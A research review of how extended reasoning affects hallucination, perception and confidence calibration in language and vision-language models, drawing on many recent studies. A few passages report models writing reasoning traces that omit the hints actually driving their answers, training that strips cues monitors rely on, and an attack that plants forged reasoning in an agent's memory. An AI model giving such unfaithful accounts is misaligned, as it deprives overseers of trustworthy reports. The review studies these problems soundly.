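Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models that accept images with the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models all hallucinated more on five tests of visual perception. Since those models also differ in their weights, the researchers then varied the length of reasoning within five models. They limited the number of tokens, inserted "Wait", or changed the model's internal states directly. For the last method, they averaged the states at each layer $\ell$ over long traces and over short ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model was reasoning:

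$$S^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = S^{\ell} + \alpha\,(S^{\ell}_{\text{long}} - S^{\ell}_{\text{short}}), \qquad -0.15 \le \alpha \le 0.15.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the reasoning longer and a negative one makes it shorter.

Accuracy typically rose and then fell as reasoning got longer, and it peaked earlier on perception tasks than on visual mathematics. A trace with no real content gave worse results than normal reasoning on both, so some reasoning seems to help even with perception. But the perception traces ran only from 0 to 300 tokens, so these results can't show what happens over thousands of tokens.

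Liu and colleagues also propose a single measure of the balance between reasoning and perception, called RH-AUC. At each of $n$ lengths, the model gets a score $R_i$ on reasoning tasks and a score $H_i$ on perception tasks, where a higher $H_i$ means fewer hallucinations. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 and sorting the pairs by $R_i$, they compute the area under the curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{(R_{i+1}-R_i)(H_{i+1}+H_i)}{2}.$$

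The area under the curve is large if perception stays accurate across the whole range of reasoning scores. Nine models had areas between 0.46 and 0.63. The accuracy curves are more informative than these values, which are hard to interpret if the researchers rescaled each model's scores separately. In that case, a model whose perception steadily worsens as its reasoning improves would get 0.5, and so would a model that steadily improves at both.

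Longer reasoning doesn't always hurt performance on image tasks. *MMR-Life* (2026), which tests reasoning about several real-life images at once, found that models with longer outputs tended to score higher. But larger reasoning budgets did not improve performance on tasks that involved inferring a general pattern.

### Misleading and incomplete images

For *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025; final version 2026), Fang, Cao and colleagues collected 5,000 images that are easy to misread, such as optical illusions and cropped or manipulated photographs. Each image has three multiple-choice questions. The first asks about something plainly visible, the second includes a misleading cue, and the third builds on a false premise. Average accuracy across more than 50 models fell from 81.9% on the first kind to 55.4% on the second and 45.0% on the third.

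Those averages include models that answer directly, so they measure the effect of misleading questions rather than of reasoning. Reasoning models did consistently worse than chat models from the same family, but some pairs are poorly matched. For example, the study lists the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B as a month newer than the reasoning model QVQ-72B, so the two probably differ in more than their reasoning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.188 for the chat model and 0.325 for the reasoning model.

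Fang and colleagues ran a better test, which kept the weights the same. They asked five chat models misleading questions about images, and telling the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy in all five, by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points. Writing out reasoning can therefore make models, at least these older ones, more vulnerable to such questions.

One image shows a man beside a painting that makes characters from the film *Monsters, Inc.* appear to be coming through a door. The question begins with a long passage about hosts and guests, then asks whether the man invited the monsters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognized the painting. QVQ-72B described the man as welcoming the monsters, wrote that his actions suggested "a level of acceptance and preparation for their arrival", and answered yes.

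QVQ-72B invented the preparation, since the question had said there was no obvious sign of any. But it took the idea that the man accepted the monsters from the question. Fang and colleagues call this depth-first reasoning, in which a model commits to one interpretation and elaborates on it. The model's account departed from the image because it followed the question's story too closely.

Reasoning can also help models notice that evidence is missing. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), researchers withheld either the image or the text from models that normally received both. Reasoning raised the share of inputs that the models called insufficient from 3.7% to 8.4%. The models still missed most cases. On a set of questions about films, reasoning models called 24.1% of inputs insufficient, although restoring the missing evidence changed 78.4% of their answers.

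### When the trace contradicts the image

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), Shi, Yang and colleagues let models reason about an image, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They added "Wait, let me check the image again" to the reasoning trace and had the model continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from its normal 88.8% to 34.1% after the swap. The non-reasoning version's fell less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. Models often write such sentences unprompted, and swapping the image at those points reduced accuracy at least as much. When a model writes that it is checking the image, that is therefore poor evidence that it has done so.

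The models became less accurate as the researchers kept more of the original trace. Length alone may not explain this, because a fuller trace also contains more statements that the swap has made false, and the complete trace ends with an answer. A fairer test of length would use long traces that don't mention the altered details.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) kept the image the same and put one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of the reasoning trace. They tested ten open models. To rule out misperception, they counted only questions that a model had answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one. They also replaced the images with text containing the same facts.

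| Task | Correct after a neutral sentence | Correct after a false sentence, evidence as image | Correct after a false sentence, evidence as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 96% | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems | 94% | 78% | 87% |

On photographs, the models gave the answer implied by the false sentence 46% of the time. Even on questions a model normally answered with a probability above 99%, it was right only 47.5% of the time after the false sentence. This is strong evidence that a false claim in a trace can outweigh an image the model can read. It doesn't show that length matters, because the false claim comes first. The much better results with text suggest that findings about images may not apply to documents.

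Moving the sentence from the reasoning trace to the user's message raised Kimi-VL's accuracy on photographs from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma 4's from 84% to 37%. A model's tendency to defer to a claim in its trace is evidently different from its tendency to defer to the user.

### Attention to the image

When a model computes a new token, it combines information from earlier tokens using attention weights that add up to 1. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models gave image tokens less weight than non-reasoning models did. When the researchers lengthened the reasoning with the internal-state method, the image received even less weight and the user's instruction received more.

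The share of attention that goes to an image should fall somewhat as text accumulates. If the image takes up 500 tokens, the other text takes up 100, and all tokens get equal weight, the image receives 83% of the attention. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it receives 31%, even though the model still weights an image token as heavily as any other. This dilution can't explain why the instruction received more weight, because the instruction didn't get longer. The method used to lengthen the reasoning might explain it. The model calculates attention from its internal states, so a method that changes those states could shift attention directly. A model may also need the image less once it has described it in its reasoning.

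Researchers can test whether low attention causes the errors by increasing it. After swapping the images, Shi and colleagues doubled the attention to image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, recovering nearly half of the accuracy lost to the swap. Lyu and colleagues tried both doubling attention and a more adaptive method in two other models given false sentences. The share of correct answers changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points.

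Lyu and colleagues also found little difference in attention to the image between traces that ended in the false answer and traces that recovered. Attention in the first group was at least 74% of that in the second, and in 9 of 12 comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Low attention therefore seems to contribute to some errors, but a model can attend to the right object and still repeat a false claim about it.

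### Summaries of documents

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) varied GPT-5's reasoning effort while it summarized how-to articles, scientific papers and tables. As effort increased, the summaries scored lower on two automatic measures of faithfulness to the source but stayed about as similar to human-written summaries. GPT-5 at medium effort still had the highest average faithfulness in their main comparison, ahead of the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 with any of nine prompting methods. The researchers warn that too much reasoning can lead to "over-elaboration".

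The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. On scientific papers, the longest reasoning lowered one faithfulness score and raised the other. The first score rose from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with a budget of 256 tokens, then fell to 0.75 with 1,024. The second was 0.48 both without reasoning and with 256 tokens, and rose to 0.53 with 1,024. Each score comes from only 100 documents. The decline in GPT-5 is suggestive, but people would need to check the individual claims to confirm it.

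### Semantic drift in biographies

The idea that long texts drift away from the facts is older than reasoning models. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Llama 2 70B write biographies of 500 people and used software to check each claim. They defined semantic drift broadly, as a loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness as the text moves away from its subject. Their score finds the point $k$ that best divides a text into true claims followed by false ones:

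$$\text{drift score} = \max_k \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share true in the first } k \text{ claims} + \text{share false in the rest}\right).$$

A text that is entirely true up to some point and entirely false after it scores 1. The average score was 0.78, but a correct opening claim could be enough to produce that. About 45% of Llama's claims were true. If a biography's first claim is true and 44% of the rest are true, in random order, dividing it after the first claim already gives (1 + 0.56)/2 = 0.78.

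Shuffling the claims gives better evidence. About 40% of the biographies scored at least 0.75. For these, random orders matched or exceeded the actual score at most 2% of the time on average, so their true claims did tend to come first.

This order can arise without associative drift. Like GPT-4o's biographies, Llama's may have opened with easy facts and moved on to harder ones. If a model gets 90% of the easy facts and 30% of the hard ones right, regardless of what it has already written, its accuracy will fall as the facts get harder, and it will look as if the model drifted. The same would happen if the model ran out of reliable facts.

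Some errors do look associative. Llama wrote that the actor Matthew Perry belonged to a particular fraternity, in wording that also appears on his father's Wikipedia page. But a few examples can't show how much of the overall pattern comes from association. Llama also had no source text, so the study doesn't test whether models neglect available evidence.

Stopping the model at signs that its claims were becoming inconsistent between attempts raised the share of true claims in the biographies from 45% to 68%, but cut the average number of claims from 44 to 13. Letting the model query a question-answering system once did not help, partly because Llama handled the system's mistakes badly.

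### Returning the model to its evidence

The largest recovery came when a user's message asked Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking to check the image again after the swap, and its accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4%. Shi and colleagues had kept the full reasoning in the conversation, so long reasoning doesn't prevent a model from using the image.

A reminder inside the trace was less effective. Lyu and colleagues followed their inserted false sentence with "Let me check this condition against the image." On photographs, this raised accuracy in all ten models by 2 to 15 percentage points. But when the inserted sentence was true, the reminder led some models to treat it as doubtful. In that case, Qwen3.6-35B answered only 79.6% of chart questions correctly, although the researchers had selected questions it could answer.

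Other methods put all or part of the image back into the context during reasoning. *Beyond Static Visual Tokens* (2026) considers these methods effective for some tasks, but argues that they keep showing the model the same image patches without helping it work out where to look next. *Remember-R1* (2026) says they also increase the compute needed to run the model, and instead trains models to keep using the image throughout the reasoning trace.

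*ThinkWise* (2026) trains models to decide when to reason, and classifies 200 errors from each model. The share of errors in which the reasoning drifted away from the image fell by 6.1 percentage points, and the share caused by misreading the image fell by 8.4. Errors in reasoning and calculation made up a correspondingly larger share. Because each sample contained 200 errors, these figures show that the mix of errors changed, but not whether the total number fell.

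Lyu and colleagues measured false answers directly. They trained two models on traces in which a false sentence is checked against the image and rejected. They trained a control group of models on the same questions, but with true sentences.

| Model and training | Correct after a false sentence | Gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, no extra training | 61.1% | 27.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, control | 69.6% | 12.9% |
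| InternVL3.5-8B, trained to check | 88.4% | 4.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, no extra training | 70.3% | 21.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, control | 58.8% | 12.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, trained to check | 85.2% | 2.5% |

The benefit carried over to false sentences that began "Looking at the image", which the models had not seen in training. Both models still answered over 93% of questions correctly when the inserted sentence was true. This is the best evidence that training can make models check a trace against an image. But the researchers inserted all the false sentences, always at the start, so it has not been tested whether the same training reduces the false claims that models introduce themselves later in a long trace.

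## Do models talk themselves into uncertain claims?

When researchers put a false sentence at the start of a reasoning trace, a model can follow that sentence over the image it was given. Models also make false claims of their own, doubt them and return to them. If a claim looked more certain to the model each time, the model could end up asserting something it would at first have declined to say. Many traces read as if this had happened. In measurements, longer reasoning can raise a model's stated confidence in its wrong answers, but reasoning usually makes stated confidence more accurate overall.

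### An audit of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined what DeepSeek-R1 wrote about RFCs, the numbered public documents that define internet protocols. Their contents are fixed, so claims about them are easy to check. R1 answered each question five times, and the researchers sorted the questions into four groups by the results:

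- **Failed lookups** (439 questions) ask for a simple fact, such as which earlier document RFC 3866 replaced. At least four of the five answers were wrong, and the answers were consistent.
- **Correct explanations** (500) are "why" questions that R1 answered consistently and without errors. They serve as the control group for the failed lookups.
- **Accepted falsehoods** (484) are "why" questions with three false facts built in. At least four answers failed to correct all three.
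- **Rejected falsehoods** (92) are questions of the same type for which all five answers corrected every false fact.

Lu and colleagues call the failed lookups "seen but unlearned" because they assume the RFCs were in R1's training data. They call the accepted falsehoods "unseen or incorrect". GPT-4o mini then split the traces into claims and marked the false ones under human supervision.

| Average per trace | Correct explanations | Failed lookups | Accepted falsehoods |
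|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1,029 | 1,409 | 1,173 |
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Reflections on earlier reasoning | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words ("perhaps", "maybe") | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Hesitations ("but wait", "hold on") | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |
| Times each key claim appears (false ones in the last two columns) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

R1 reflected and hedged more than twice as often in the failed lookups as in the correct explanations. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies false claims. In their example, R1 gave RFC 3866 a wrong title and raised the possibility that it had replaced RFC 822 or RFC 1036. It then wrote out the supposed top search result from the RFC Editor's website, which repeated the wrong title, and wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

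The accepted falsehoods look different. One question was why certain network nodes must check a checksum to stop attackers from forging an authentication code. A checksum only detects damaged data and doesn't prevent forgery. R1 wrote that the authentication code should be enough without the checksum and that the idea "seems contradictory", but concluded that the standard probably required the check anyway. Across this group, R1 rejected 45% of the false facts in the questions, corrected 29% and adopted 26%. It also added about five false claims of its own per trace, often to make sense of the question. This is a little like what the witnesses did when an interviewer pressed them to describe things that never happened.

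### Hard questions and honest doubt

The counts can't show that reflection caused the errors, because the researchers chose the groups by how the answers turned out. The tasks also differ, since a failed lookup requires one particular document number, while a correct explanation can draw on general knowledge of how a protocol works. A model that can't recall a number will go through candidates, which makes its trace longer and more hesitant, and it will probably also get the answer wrong. Hedging rises from 16 to 26 words per 1,000 tokens, so longer traces can't fully explain the increase, but the difficulty of the questions could.

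The two groups with false premises make a fairer comparison, because their questions came from the same process. R1's traces were slightly longer when it rejected the false facts than when it accepted them (1,254 tokens versus 1,173). The published tables don't include reflections or hedging for the rejected falsehoods, so it is unclear in which case R1 reflected more.

Reflection evidently removes false claims as well as keeping them. In the failed lookups, R1 corrected or rejected 54% of its false claims and adopted 46%. In the correct explanations, it adopted 74%, although these traces contained fewer than one false claim each on average.

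Counts of hedging words are the hardest to interpret. "Perhaps it was RFC 822" is an accurate report of uncertainty, and a reader who sees it is less likely to be misled. It contributes to false confidence only if the model later drops the "perhaps" without new evidence, which these counts can't show. Some hedging words may not reflect doubt at all. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 papers and company reports available by 30 August 2026, cites work suggesting that reasoning training can increase deliberative language without increasing the behaviours that go with correct answers.

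### Two models of growing confidence

Lu and colleagues describe how confidence might change when a model returns to a claim. Let $c_p$ be the claim when it first appears and $c_q$ the same claim when the model revisits it. In simplified notation,

$$\text{conf}(c_q) - \text{conf}(c_p) = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g.$$

Here $f$ is the effect, positive or negative, of the reasoning that led back to the claim. The term $g$ is a bias toward claims that match the user's question, which the researchers attribute to training models to follow instructions. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term counts. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.5$, $f = -0.2$ and $g = 0.4$, confidence rises by 0.1 even though the reasoning counted against the claim.

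This explanation fits the accepted falsehoods fairly well, since those questions push the model toward a particular false claim. It fits the failed lookups less well. A question about which document RFC 3866 replaced doesn't favour any candidate, so $g$ gives the model little reason to settle on one. The researchers didn't measure any of these quantities, and they acknowledge that they judged confidence by reading the traces.

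*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism, "hypothesis lock-in," that doesn't depend on the question. In this account, the first few tokens of a reasoning trace commit the model to a guess. Later tokens depend on that guess, so they tend to agree with it, and the model's confidence grows with this agreement. The later tokens don't change whether the guess is right. If first guesses are right 30% of the time and average confidence rises from 40% to 80%, the model goes from slightly to severely overconfident while its accuracy stays at 30%. If it were told to answer only when more than 50% confident, it would also switch from declining questions to answering them, and most of its answers would be wrong.

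The derivation holds only if the model never abandons its first guess. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models do abandon guesses, and R1's traces contain many examples.

### Correcting the first false claim

If an early error causes the later ones, correcting it should often fix the answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on 40 reasoning traces with false outcomes. OpenAI's o3 found the first false claim in each trace and wrote a correction in the style of the model's own reasoning, starting with a word like "Hmm". The researchers inserted the correction before, at or after the false claim, deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue from there. Human reviewers then judged the new trace and answer.

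The model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, but the corrections reversed only 22.5% of the false outcomes. Yu and colleagues warn that the two rates are based on different aggregates, so dividing them does not give the share of accepted corrections that worked. No whole number of cases out of 40, 120 or 150 gives 71.83%, so that figure is probably an average of several rates. Corrections near the start of the trace had more effect than later ones.

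At face value, this is evidence against the simplest version of error compounding. When the correction came before the first false claim, the remaining text contained no identified errors, yet many answers were still wrong. A model that doesn't know the fact can make a different mistake. In one case from the study, the model rejected the correction and then made new false claims.

But the experiment is weaker than it looks, in both directions:

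- A 14-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's outputs, wrote the continuations. It may lack facts that R1 knows.
- In the questions with false premises, the source of the trouble was still in the question after the edit.
- Reviewers counted an outcome as false if the answer contained any factual error, so a correction could fix the original mistake and still count as a failure.
- The paper reports no reversal rate for traces cut at the same point without a correction. The researchers had kept questions where at least four of five answers were wrong, so up to a fifth of R1's answers may have been right anyway. A reversal rate of 22.5% might therefore owe little to the corrections.

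The answers also didn't always follow from the edited traces. Reviewers found that the trace supported the answer in 80% of edited failed lookups but apparently in only 48% of edited accepted falsehoods. Even successfully repairing the reasoning may not change the answer if the model bases its answer on something else.

### Why a trace may not show what produced the answer

Anthropic demonstrated this problem in April 2025 by giving reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. But the traces often left it out and justified the answer in other ways.

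Later studies that change cues or alter parts of the trace have also found, according to Yu and colleagues, that a trace sometimes influences the answer and sometimes rationalizes it. The difference is harder to detect from a model's behaviour when the answer is wrong than when it is right, which is a problem for research on fabrication. Training that penalizes long traces can also remove the cues that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy. Many commercial models show users only a summary of the trace, so users can't check the steps it omits.

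A reasoning trace alone can't show whether a model talked itself into a claim. The announcement about John Mylopoulos that gpt-oss-20b "remembered", for example, may have led to its wrong answer, or may only have justified an answer the model was already likely to give. The text would be the same in both cases, so reading more traces won't distinguish them, but it might be possible to do so by cutting traces short, editing them or measuring the model's confidence as it reasons.

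A model could persuade itself even when its reasoning trace is unfaithful, because a rationalization written to defend a guess stays in the context and could strengthen that guess. Lyu and colleagues showed that a false sentence in the context can change an answer.

### Stated confidence at different lengths

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is and compare its replies with its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap in each group:

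$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, however, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose by much more.

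On questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, calibration error rose with longer reasoning, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, the error equals the average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers. This is the best direct evidence for growing confidence, but the effect is modest and the models were overconfident to begin with. Most reasoning models in the study typically gave confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers.

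A further experiment separated reading a trace from writing it. A fresh copy of the model read the first copy's trace and rated how confident it was in the answer. When the prompt was neutral, confidence tended to rise. When the prompt asked for flaws in the reasoning, overconfidence fell in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but grew in Claude. Reading a trace can apparently raise confidence even in a copy that didn't write it, although with the neutral prompt the second copy also saw the first copy's confidence rating and may have anchored on that.

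Two other studies are relevant to this argument but add little to it. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with larger token budgets. But it was guessing how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to a statement, not rating its own answers. Hiremath and Hiremath tested their lock-in model on 47 trick questions. They ran only one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, at several budgets. Its calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then 0.015 as the budget grew, although the lock-in model predicts an eventual rise. They also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. The calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

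### How doubt improves calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, provide the main evidence against the idea that models talk themselves into uncertain claims. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. One pair was Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, which would have kept the weights fixed. But the tables list exactly the same scores for Qwen3 with reasoning as for a different model, QwQ, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

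Another of their tests does hold the weights fixed. They gave three non-reasoning models three examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning to imitate. Calibration improved in all three on both sets of factual questions. For GLM-4-32B, calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA.

Yoon and colleagues also stopped the traces after each tenth of their length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence rating. In reasoning models, calibration mostly improved as the trace went on, while accuracy changed little. In one trace, the model gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every point. Its confidence rose when it wrote that he had created the council of 500, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. An invented fact might well have raised confidence in a wrong answer in the same way, but if this usually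 happened, calibration should have got worse along the trace.

One experiment tested which parts of the reasoning trace affected the model's confidence. GPT-4.1 removed different kinds of text from the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which then rated its confidence again.

| Trace | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the closing assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
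| Without phrases like "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.359 |

This comes closer to testing self-persuasion than anything in the RFC audit, because the researchers edited the reasoning trace themselves. Removing the hedging made the model overconfident, so hedging words in a trace seem to restrain confidence. Reducing the trace to a one-sided case for the answer worsened calibration the most, but the model was then about as badly calibrated as it was with no trace at all. One-sided reasoning therefore removed the benefit of reasoning without adding much further overconfidence.

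The results of Mei and colleagues are compatible with this. Reasoning can improve calibration on average while raising confidence in the answers that stay wrong, especially on obscure questions like those in SimpleQA, where the model has little relevant knowledge to recall. More text alone doesn't seem to help, since calibration didn't reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues used "Wait" to force longer reasoning.

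### Signs of error that reasoning hides

A model's uncertainty shows in the probability it gives to its answer as well as in the confidence it states. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this probability on multiple-choice questions. It used entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, to measure how widely the probability was spread over the options. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability. On a set of science questions, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67% to 88% and cut the entropy by 93%. But wrong answers now received high probabilities too, and the chance that a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one fell from 78% to 70%.

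Part of this apparent growth in confidence may be trivial. Once a trace contains the conclusion that the answer is B, the model only has to copy the letter, so it will give B a high probability even if the conclusion was shaky. The probability then measures agreement with the trace more than confidence in the answer.

Cheng and colleagues then tested methods for detecting hallucinations in longer answers and summaries. Reasoning made detection worse in 440 of 768 combinations of model, prompt, method and data (57%). Detection worsened most with methods that ask the model to evaluate itself. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model justified a wrong answer by citing "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

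Comparing several independent answers was a more robust way to detect the model's uncertainty, because the answers still differed from one another even when a single answer no longer showed any doubt. In the same example, the right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 attempts in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

### Evidence about causes

Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources, looking for a study in which one specific change made a model better at reasoning but less factually reliable, with everything else held equal. They found none, so nobody has isolated a trade-off between the two abilities. The review doesn't rule out that longer reasoning increases fabrication, because a study showing this would not meet their criterion unless it also showed that reasoning ability improved.

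They also grade the evidence for five possible mechanisms. They find limited or mixed evidence that unchecked claims accumulate and that models favour relevant claims over supported ones. They find broader support for the ideas that rewards favour answering and that signals of uncertainty can change what a model does, although this last effect may not carry over to new settings.

Yu and colleagues find direct evidence that models reuse errors in one setting, where an attacker puts forged reasoning into an AI agent's memory and the agent later relies on it. This shows that a model can build on false reasoning it finds in its own records, but not how often it builds on its own errors. To measure that, they propose giving models supported, unsupported and refuted premises, varying whether anything independent checks the premises, and counting how often later steps use them.

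## How far does the comparison with human memory hold?

A false sentence in a reasoning trace can change a model's answer, and an imagined detail can become part of a person's memory. These may still be different processes, because similar mistakes can have different causes. The comparison has five parts, and for most of them there is evidence only of similar behaviour.

| Part | In people | In models | Likeness |
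|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Imagining an event raises confidence that it happened | Some traces invent support for a guess and then assert it | Behaviour only, and the effect of detail is untested |
| Repetition | Repeated statements seem truer | Some small models rate repeated statements as truer | Behaviour only, in some models |
| Related concepts | Related words bring an unread word to mind | Related facts aid recall, but related words cause few false recognitions | Behaviour, with a possible overlap in mechanism |
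| Source monitoring | People mistake imagined details for real ones | Models can mistake where a word or concept came from | Behaviour, with some evidence about mechanism |
| Pressure to answer | Witnesses who must answer invent details | Models fabricate answers to questions they could decline | Behaviour only |

### Detail and repetition

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 models on the same 80 tasks, such as improvising a repair with a limited set of tools, and scored each response for imagination (new content that the task allowed) and hallucination (content that it did not). On all 55 tasks with enough variation to test, models that scored higher on imagination tended to score lower on hallucination (median correlation −0.63). We would expect the opposite if imagining and fabricating were the same tendency.

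Part of this may come from the scoring, which gives credit only for novelty that passes a check for support. But Tang and colleagues also looked at particular kinds of imagination and hallucination, correcting for general ability and for anything the two scores had in common. Of the 23 correlations that remained, 22 were negative. This is good evidence that imaginative models don't generally fabricate more. However, the comparison is between different models, whereas imagination inflation is a change within one person, so it doesn't show what happens when a single model adds detail to a claim it has low confidence in.

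Some studies test repetition more directly. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that put the effect at half a standard deviation. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) looked for the effect in four models by repeating statements in simulated social media feeds. Gemma-3-4b rated repeated statements as truer than unseen ones, while GPT-5-nano showed no such effect and was slightly sceptical of repeated content. The other two models showed patterns that didn't match the effect.

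The usual explanation for why people believe repeated statements is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and they take this ease as a sign of truth. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) describes model components called induction heads, which find an earlier passage matching the current words and copy what came next. A wrong date could therefore keep recurring in a reasoning trace through copying alone, a simpler process than the one proposed for people.

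### Two studies of the word-list task

Two studies from 2025 gave language models the task in which people falsely remember *bread* after reading *dough* and *flour*. Neither study used extended reasoning, and they reached opposite conclusions. Cao and colleagues concluded that models are susceptible to these false memories, as people are. De Langis, Park and colleagues, in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, concluded that larger models are not.

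The table shows how often models said a list contained a word that wasn't on it. The "missing word" is the one that all the words on a list suggest, like *bread*.

| Model | Study | Missing words accepted | Other unseen words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Cao and colleagues | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | de Langis and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
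| Llama 3.1 8B | de Langis and colleagues | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | de Langis and colleagues | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | de Langis and colleagues | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions, and the disagreement is largely about what counts as an effect. In the study that de Langis and colleagues use as a baseline, people accepted 70% of the missing words, and every model accepted far fewer. Cao and colleagues compare missing words with other unseen words, and found that GPT-4.1 accepted the missing ones 6 percentage points more often. De Langis and colleagues found a similar gap of 7 points in Llama 3.1 8B but stress that the larger models were nearly perfect. GPT-4.1's gap may also be partly chance, because it accepted 11.4% of the missing words, which is only about one per test of eight lists. Qwen2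 7B accepted missing words no more often than other unseen words, so its errors are not false memories of this kind.

The prompts may explain why GPT-4.1 did worse than the three large open models. Cao and colleagues told the model to act as a participant in a memory experiment, which might have encouraged it to imitate human mistakes, while de Langis and colleagues averaged their results over 30 versions of the prompt. But Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B rejected every missing word with the same prompt as GPT-4.1, so neither prompt wording nor model size can fully explain the difference. The two studies had no models in common, so running GPT-4.1 with the 30 prompts would help settle the question.

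Neither study tests memory in the human sense, because the lists stayed in the context and the models could check each word against them. Another experiment by Cao and colleagues tells us more about association. GPT-4.1 studied pairs of invented object and location names, then judged whether pairs had appeared. It wrongly accepted 16.9% of new combinations when each name belonged to only one pair, and 52.5% when each belonged to 20, though it still recognized nearly all the real pairs. False acceptances also rose from 12.7% early in the test to 64.9% near the end, as the context grew.

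People, too, make more of these errors when items have more associations. But in ACT-R, a theory of human memory that includes spreading activation, extra associations should weaken the evidence for real pairs. In GPT-4.1 that evidence stayed strong, while the evidence for false pairs grew. This fits a different family of theories of human memory, in which an item feels more familiar the more it resembles everything studied. Cao and colleagues caution that similar behaviour doesn't establish a shared mechanism. A long reasoning trace full of names and dates might likewise make a new combination seem already established, but the experiment didn't involve reasoning.

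### Recognizing their own words

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) tested source monitoring in six Gemma 3 and Llama models. The models had to copy the second word in some word pairs and supply it in others. They then had to say whether they had supplied each second word themselves.

When the question came straight after each pair, the models recognized all of their own words. When it came after a block of pairs, they correctly attributed 66.4% of the words they had been given but only 47.6% of their own. People show a similar bias, often mistaking words they imagined for words they saw.

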